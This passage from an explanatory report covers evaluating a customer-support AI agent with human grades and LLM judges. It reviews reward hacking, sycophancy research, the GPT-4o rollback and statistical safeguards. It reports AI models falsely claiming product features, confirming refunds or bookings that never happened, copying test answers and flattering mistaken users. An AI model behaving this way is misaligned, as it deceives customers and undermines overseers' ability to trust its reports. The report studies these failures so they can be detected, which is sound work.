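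The critique weakens the question-answering result as evidence about well-run training. It doesn't overturn the measurements of the graders, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

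A judge that reads the support conversation but not the order record is in much the same position as the reward model in the disputed setup, which reads the argument but not the story. Wen's graders were also short of time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, they could read perhaps a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so having the passage in front of them was of limited use.

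### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Graders can also lack information because the consequences haven't happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer bought one or none, then rated the service.

The researchers measured the true value of each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

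When training used ratings given right after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose steadily but the true value to customers fell. For a model based on Llama 2, true value ended below zero, so customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. In one conversation, a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, and the model falsely claimed that two of the options had it. When the ratings were given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and true value both rose.

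A language model played the customers and supplied the training ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would be fooled. But in an online study with real participants, the models trained on later ratings did better on both objective value and satisfaction. The simulated result closely fits the support company's problem, because a customer who believes a refund is coming is satisfied when the lead grades the conversation.

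### How agreement becomes a reward

Sycophancy is the most studied way of pleasing people without helping them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgment.

In two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

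Shapira and colleagues worked out how optimisation enlarges such a preference. In a simple version of their model, a user states a false belief, and a share p of the original model's responses agree with it. Raters who compare an agreeing response with a correcting one choose the agreeing one with probability a, whichever two responses they see. A reward model that learns these preferences exactly gives agreeing responses a higher reward by log(a/(1 − a)). Training with strength β then changes the share of agreeing responses to

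p(a/(1 − a))^β / [ p(a/(1 − a))^β + 1 − p ]

If the original model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its responses (p) and raters choose agreement 60% of the time, the share of responses that agree rises to 27% at a β of 1, 65% at 5 and 94% at 10. At the two higher values, a mild preference among raters has become the model's normal behaviour. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, the same pressure from β has little effect at first.

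When responses vary more, the direction depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer one response to another. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

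The researchers derived the link from human bias to biased reward mathematically. They measured the reward models, but not the people whose preferences trained them. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because that person may hold the false belief.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. The versions ranged from base models, trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. Yao and colleagues separated two behaviours that earlier studies had often mixed.

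One such behaviour is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their ranking.

The other is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Finished assistants typically abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models already did this after supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses, and before any preference training. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2.

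These were mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering with a single letter, so the pattern may differ in larger models that reason before answering. But a support agent may well give in to mistaken customers before its team has tuned anything. If the lead likes agreeable conversations, each round of revision can then favour the versions that give in most.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

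The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that users soon complained that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on April 27 and began fully restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

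OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), gave more detail and was more cautious about the cause.

OpenAI reported that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes involving memory and fresher data. Offline tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

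OpenAI was less certain about what caused the behaviour. It said that each change "may have played a part", and believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings, which would have helped show how much they contributed.

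The A/B tests were a weak check on this problem because OpenAI's measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn more approval could do well in such a test whether its answers had become better or only more flattering. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has already misled people in real products. They regard ratings from hired annotators as an importantly different case.

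OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

### When approval is the goal

Learning to please people can also be what a team wants. For tone, taste and much of what people mean by helpfulness, their approval is part of what makes the work good. Nobody can look up how warm an apology should be or how long a reply should be. An agent that learns from the lead's grades to put the answer first and leave out jargon has improved, and a judge that has learned her taste is working as intended, provided that customers share that taste.

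*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, says the most compelling way to understand what the method does is to look at style. In one of its examples, a large base model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to discuss a senator and a gambling law. An assistant that stops after the name may know no more than the base model, but most people would find it far more useful.

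Human preference can also favour accuracy. Shapira's reward models didn't favour agreement on 60 to 70% of the questions, and in Chandna's corrected run, a reward learned from general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Approval becomes risky where a reply can look right without being right. That depends on whether anything besides the grader's impression could settle the matter, and on whether the grader has the time and knowledge to check it. A single support reply can contain very different cases:

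| Part of the reply | Independent check | Can the lead check it while grading? | What her approval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the apology | None beyond people's reactions | Yes, by reading it | The goal itself, if customers share her taste |
| Whether policy allows the refund | The written policy | Yes, if she knows the current rules | Correctness, fairly well |
| Whether the agent issued the refund | The order record | Only if she opens it | How convincing the claim is, unless she looks |
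| Whether the suggested repair will work | What happens to the product | No, the result comes later | How plausible the advice sounds |

A single pass/fail grade combines all four. If the agent becomes warmer and also starts to confirm refunds it hasn't issued, the lead's pass rate can rise for both a good reason and a bad one.

Tone can be more than a matter of taste, too. OpenAI wrote that the April update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users know best whether they liked a reply, but it may not be clear until weeks after they press the thumbs-up button whether it was good for them to hear.

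## Which safeguards reduce these risks, and what do they cost?

No single safeguard covers all of these failures. A sealed test set can expose a judge that has overfit its tuning set, but it can't expose an agent whose false refund promises also convince the person grading the test. The table lists each safeguard, the failure it addresses and the kind of support it has.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support | Main cost |
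|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning, selection and final sets | Overfitting to the graded items | Proof | More human grades |
| Thresholdout and the Ladder | Overfitting to a reused held-out set | Proof, with small experiments | Thousands of grades before the guarantee means much |
| Fresh human grades of the current agent | Wrong pass rates after drift or optimisation | Proof, if the grades are right | Grading after each major revision |
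| Mechanical checks on each revision | Broken or bloated prompts | One field report | Little computing, some upkeep |
| Unpassable test cases | Agents that copy the answers | One field report | One case per test set |
| Rubrics fitted to verified outcomes | Failures that read like successes | One small experiment | A way to verify outcomes |
| A second judge outside the loop | Exploitation of the first judge | Practice | Extra judge runs |
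| Blind regrading of high-scoring outputs | Exploitation of the judge | Practice | A few dozen grades per revision |

### Three sets of graded conversations

A careful team keeps three sets of human-graded conversations. In the tuning set, it reads the conversations where the judge's grades differ from the human grades and edits the judge's prompt to fix the mismatches. It uses the selection set only to choose between finished prompts. It opens the final set once, after freezing the prompt and the model version, and reports the result whatever it is. That result is a fair estimate because nothing in the final set influenced the judge.

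Related items have to go in the same set, or the final set will contain near-copies of items in the tuning set. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) puts all of an agent's attempts at one task into the same set. A support team can do the same with each customer's conversations.

The size of the final set depends on the margin of error the team wants. If it expects agreement p and wants a 95% margin of m, it needs about

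n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

grades. For 90% agreement and a margin of five points, this gives 138, or roughly 140. A ten-point margin takes about 35 grades and a three-point margin about 385. If each conversation takes the support lead four minutes, 140 take her a little over nine hours.

The five-point margin applies only to overall agreement. If the lead fails 20% of the 140 conversations, the set contains about 28 fails. If the judge catches 85% of those, the margin on that catch rate is about 13 points. A score of 90% also doesn't show that the true agreement rate is above 90%. For the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 90%, the judge must match 133 of the 140 grades, and a judge with a true agreement rate of 95% would do that only about 60% of the time.

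### Testing more than once

A team that tests several versions on one sealed set has to allow for the extra chances of a lucky score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k versions that the team fixed before seeing any results:

P( at least one measured rate is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The bound is loose, so a team can instead use the normal approximation from the formula above and divide the 5% error allowance by the number of versions (a Bonferroni correction). To get a five-point margin that holds for every version at once, the team then needs about 140 grades for one version, 210 for three, 280 for ten and 330 for 20.

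This correction fails if the team sees detailed results for each version before writing the next. It still works if a colleague holds the sealed set and reports only "passed" or "failed", without showing anyone the mismatches, and if the team stops at the first pass. The team then writes its third version knowing only that the first two failed. It would have written the same version for any sealed set on which they failed, so the list of versions doesn't depend on the details of the set.

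With 140 sealed conversations and a pass mark of 126, a judge that truly agrees with the human grades 80% of the time would have about a 1% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with 39% on the 50 tuning conversations. A judge with a true agreement of 87% would still probably pass at least once in ten attempts, which is a good reason to keep the number of attempts small.

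**Thresholdout** gives the team more than one word of feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed it so that an analyst can reuse a held-out set while learning very little about it. For a judge, it works like this:

1. The team sets a tolerance T and a budget B, the number of times the program may reveal a held-out score.
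2. The program measures the judge's agreement on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, the program returns the tuning score. The team learns only that this score was about right.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with fresh random noise added, and reduces B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, the program stops answering.

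If T is four points and we ignore the noise, a team whose judge scores 88% on the tuning set and 86% on the held-out set is told 88%. If the judge scores 90% and 84%, the team is told 84% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise stops the team from working out individual grades by comparing many answers. A one-sided version gives the held-out score only when the tuning score is too high, which is usually the case that matters.

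Dwork and colleagues prove that with Thresholdout, the number of questions a held-out set can safely answer can grow exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. With ordinary reuse, the number of safe questions grows only in proportion to the set's size, according to *The Generic Holdout*. But the proof's constants are so large that for ten questions, at most one of which may reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about four million grades for a five-point tolerance at 95% confidence. Thresholdout may work with fewer in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a team with 140.

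**The Ladder** reveals a new score only when a version clearly beats the best one so far. Blum and Hardt describe it for competitions that rank entries by error, and the same steps work for agreement:

1. The program stores the best score so far and the verdicts behind it.
2. It runs the new version on the held-out set and finds the conversations on which the two versions differ in whether they match the human grade.
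3. It computes a margin s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences across all n conversations.
4. If the new version beats the old score by more than the margin, the program publishes the new score and stores it.
5. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell a slightly better version from a much worse one.

Suppose the best judge matches 120 of 140 human grades. A new version fixes seven mismatches and creates three, for a total of 124. The gain of four exceeds the margin of about 3.2 conversations, so the program reports the new score. If the version had fixed six and created four, the gain of two would have been below the margin, and the program would have repeated the old score of 120.

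Blum and Hardt prove that the error of an earlier, fixed-margin form of the Ladder grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n after k submissions scored on n labels, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √(k/n). They tested the automatic margin by simulating an attacker who combines random guesses that happen to score well. On 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range that chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but the replay couldn't show a benefit because little overfitting had occurred.

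The Ladder needs more than 25,000 grades to guarantee that the total error stays within ten points over ten submissions. Blum and Hardt call the significance test behind the automatic margin mainly heuristic, because it ignores repeated testing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts submitting, so three engineers who each keep their own Ladder on the same set could need three times as many grades. For ten attempts, a small team does better with 280 grades and pass/fail answers, or with a fresh set of 140 grades for each attempt.

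### Reporting the agent's pass rate

These methods protect the estimate of the judge's agreement. The company also needs the agent's pass rate, and the judge's errors distort it. If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards from the judge's figure:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This formula usually treats "pass" as the positive class, the reverse of the convention used so far, so TPR is the share of good conversations the judge passes and TNR is the share of bad ones it fails. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the agent's conversations, with a TPR of 0.93 and a TNR of 0.85. The estimate is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.78, or about 83%.

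Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human grades with many judge verdicts. It starts with the judge's pass rate on a large number of conversations and adds the average gap between human and judge on the graded ones:

estimate = judge's pass rate on N conversations + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on n conversations

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 conversations, and the lead grades a random 140 others from the same agent. She passes eight that the judge failed and fails four that the judge passed. Her pass rate on those 140 is therefore 4/140, or 2.9 points, higher than the judge's, so the estimated pass rate is 82.9%. If the judge is poor, the method remains valid but gives a wider confidence interval. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human grades only weakly.

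The next table compares the margins for a true pass rate of 83%, the same error rates, 1,000 judged conversations and 140 human grades, using large-sample approximations:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±6.2 points |
| Error-rate formula, with both rates measured on the 140 | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the judge | ±4.5 points |

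In this case the error-rate formula is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. It saves work only if the team measures the error rates once and applies them to many later batches. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference gives a margin of error that would otherwise take about 260 human grades, so the lead has roughly 120 fewer conversations to grade.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far to rely on judges when ranking several systems from pairwise comparisons. If a team ranks ten agents using only n human comparisons, the expected excess error is about 9/(2n). If it uses the judges' common ranking scores and needs the human comparisons only to set their scale, the error is about Δ + 1/(2n), where Δ is the mismatch between judges and people that more data can't remove. Relying on the judges therefore gives a lower error while nΔ is below 4. With a Δ of 0.02,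 that means up to about 200 human comparisons, beyond which using the human comparisons alone is more accurate. This calculation assumes the judges' scores are known exactly.

### Grades from the current agent

All these corrections assume that the judge errs in the same way on the graded conversations as on the rest. Suppose a revised agent learns to describe imaginary refunds convincingly. The agent's true pass rate is 75%, but the judge now fails only 40% of its bad conversations, down from 85%, and passes about 85% of its conversations overall. Using the old error rates, the formula raises that figure to 89%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

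A judge's errors can also cancel in one batch of conversations but not in another. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* for teams that choose which comparisons to send to a judge. For example, a judge's pass rate might be ten percentage points too high on refund disputes and ten points too low on delivery questions. With equal numbers of each, its overall pass rate is correct. If disputes rise to 80% of the conversations, the overall pass rate is six points too high.

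Causal Judge Evaluation, the method from Landesberg and Narayan, deals with this by testing the calibration again for each new system. It uses trusted labels to learn a curve that turns each judge score into an expected label, then averages the converted scores over all outputs. Its confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in the curve as well as in the sample. For each new agent, the team labels a small fresh sample and tests whether

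average of (trusted label − converted judge score) = 0

If the average gap is clearly above or below zero, the old curve no longer fits and the team has to learn a new one. The check has one success, on a deliberately adversarial system, but a single case doesn't show how often it would miss such a system. With 50 pass/fail grades and a judge as accurate as the one in the table, the average gap has a margin of about eight points, so the check could easily miss a smaller error.

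A team that keeps only the judge's high-confidence verdicts still needs fresh human grades, because the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* requires calibration items from the same source as the new ones.

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Some errors don't need a judge or a statistician to find them. Wahi responded to the failures in the contract and code-quality loops by dividing the work among several components. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt and a third reviews the draft. None of the three can run tests or edit files. A separate coordinator does that, and it applies a draft p to the prompt S only if

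M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M is 1 if the draft passes every mechanical check and T is 1 if the reviewing model approves it. The coordinator then reruns the agent and keeps the change only if the pass rate R hasn't fallen:

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

The reviewing model can't override a failed mechanical check. The checks limit a draft to one added example and two edits, or five edits if the diagnosing model has asked for a restructuring. The draft may not tell the agent to read files, search or run commands. The edited prompt must still load correctly and specify the same output format.

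Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds across ten test sets. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that reading a prompt doesn't show how an agent will behave with it.

The other seven are less impressive than they look. Two were drafts that had too many examples only because the drafting model's instructions allowed three and the mechanical check allowed one. Another was the empty rubric that won in the early prototype, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The pass-rate rule also has a gap when a judge supplies the pass rate, since the preamble of standard terms that the contract judge scored highly would easily have satisfied the rule.

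Wahi also froze a holdout at the start of each run and showed the coordinator only the overall pass rate on it. On the largest test set, the agent's pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence and defends a claim of generalisation only for this test set. But the held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move a result by one case. The same judge scored both groups, so the holdout couldn't reveal a change that raised the judge's scores without improving the agent's work.

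**Unpassable test cases** detect agents that have found the answers. The idea came from an accidental error in one of the 47 contract cases, whose reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An agent that analysed the contract honestly would not do that, so perfect scores revealed which agents had copied the stored answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any score of 100%. The support company could plant a conversation whose reference answer includes an arbitrary code absent from the conversation. An agent could still avoid detection by copying the other answers and failing that case on purpose.

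These measures use few tokens, the small units of text that models process. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

Wahi lists three failures as open because no mechanical check addresses them. They include judges that treat a punctuation error as worse than an illegal contract term, and judges that reject a sound explanation because it lacks the expected words. Leniency has only a partial remedy, which Wahi hasn't measured. The reviewing model is also a language-model judge, and the drafting model gets up to three attempts to pass its review, so it may learn to write what the reviewer accepts.

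### Rubrics fitted to verified outcomes

RubricForge, a system by Quinn and colleagues, uses the GEPA prompt search to fit a rubric to outcomes that a program has verified, rather than to grades that people gave from the text alone. In simulated customer service, for instance, the program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The finished judge reads only the record of the conversation and the agent's actions, so a team can use it where no such program exists.

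They tested the rubric on 62 new customer-service attempts, 52 of which had failed, and compared it with the general rubric the search had started from.

| | General rubric | Fitted rubric | Failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts wrongly passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Successful attempts recognised (of 10) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement with the true outcome | 72.6% | 77.4% | 83.9% |

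The fitted rubric reduced false passes from nine to six and made no new mistakes. In one of the three corrected cases, the booking system had returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. An agent can learn to exploit a judge that passes such cases. The reduction is a third, not the "roughly half" that Quinn and colleagues claim, and three corrections could easily be luck (p = 0.248). Both versions of the judge also missed eight of the ten successes. On a shopping task, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

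The experiment also shows why a selection set can't replace a final test. The search chose the best of six rubrics on 26 validation attempts. That rubric's agreement was 11.5 points higher than the starting rubric's on those attempts, but 4.8 points higher on the test attempts.

All the results come from one small model with 7 billion parameters, which served as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might gain more or less. If a program can verify an outcome, the company may not need a judge for it. For example, a program can compare every promised refund with the order record, while the judge assesses tone and clarity.

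### A second judge and blind regrading

A second judge, preferably from another provider, can help show whether the agent has learned to exploit the first judge's errors. The team runs it on each version of the agent but doesn't use its scores to choose between versions. If the first judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 92% while the second's stays near 80%, the lead should read the conversations on which they disagree. If both rise, that is weaker evidence that the agent has improved, because two judges that see only the text can pass the same false promise. The second judge stops being an independent check once the team revises the agent to raise that judge's scores.

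The lead can look for exploitation where it is most likely to appear by regrading high-scoring outputs. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a trick that earns high scores from the judge, and all of them fall in the tenth of conversations that the judge passes with the highest confidence. A random sample of 30 conversations has about a 26% chance of including at least one, compared with 96% for a sample of 30 from that top tenth. The lead should grade the sample mixed with ordinary conversations, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and with the order record open. The team can't use this sample to estimate the overall pass rate, because it chose the conversations for their scores.

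The support for both measures comes from reasoning and practice. None of the experiments described so far compared a team that used these measures with one that didn't.

### A protocol for the support company

The company already has 50 graded conversations. A careful version of the loop would use the following grades, including the original 50:

| Purpose | Human grades |
|---|---|
| Tuning set (the existing conversations) | 50 |
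| Repeat grading of old conversations | 20 |
| Selection set | 50 |
| Final test of the judge | 140 |
| Final test of the agent | 140 |
| High-scoring conversations from the new agent | 30 |
| Total | 430 |

At four minutes each, the 380 new grades take about 25 hours. The limits below are examples, which the company can adjust based on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. It should write down its limits before it starts.

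1. **Check the standard.** The lead compares the rubric with the current written policy and regrades 20 of the old conversations without seeing her earlier grades. If more than two change, she settles the standard and regrades the set before anyone tunes the judge.
2. **Tune the judge.** The team writes at most ten versions of the prompt using the 50 conversations. Every new rule has to make sense for conversations outside the set. The best three versions go to the selection set, and the team keeps the winner.
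3. **Test the judge once.** The team freezes the prompt and model version, then runs the judge on 140 random conversations from the current agent. It passes if it matches at least 126 grades and catches at least 75% of the human fails. The judge in the original example caught only six of ten fails, so it would probably not pass. If the judge fails, these conversations join the tuning set and the team may try once more with 140 new ones. After a second failure, people keep grading the agent.
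4. **Revise the agent.** The team tries at most five versions and stops early if the frozen judge passes 85% of a version's conversations on fresh requests. A program rejects any version that promises refunds missing from the order record. The second judge scores every version but has no say in the choice.
5. **Test the agent.** The lead grades 140 random conversations from the chosen version, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team combines them with 1,000 other judge verdicts through prediction-powered inference. It releases the agent if the estimated pass rate is at least 85% and the lower end of the interval is at least 80%. The lead also checks the 30 high-scoring conversations, and any new kind of serious failure blocks the release.
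6. **Watch for change.** The lead grades 20 random conversations a month. A policy change means regrading every conversation it affects, and a new judge model means repeating step 3. Another full set of grades is also due when the agent's behaviour changes noticeably, or when the two judges' pass rates move apart by more than five points.

If the company can afford only one set of 140 new grades, it should use them on the final agent. They measure the agent's quality directly and test the judge on the conversations that matter most. However, the team may discover only at the end that it has been optimising against a bad judge for weeks.

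Some risks remain even if the company follows every step. If the lead finds no example of a particular failure in 140 conversations, that failure could still occur in about 2% of all conversations. Advice that goes wrong weeks later will look fine in every test unless the company follows up with customers. All the human grades also come from one person, so her mistakes can pass through every stage unless someone else checks a sample. The protocol has not been tested as a whole, and the support for its parts ranges from proofs to common sense.
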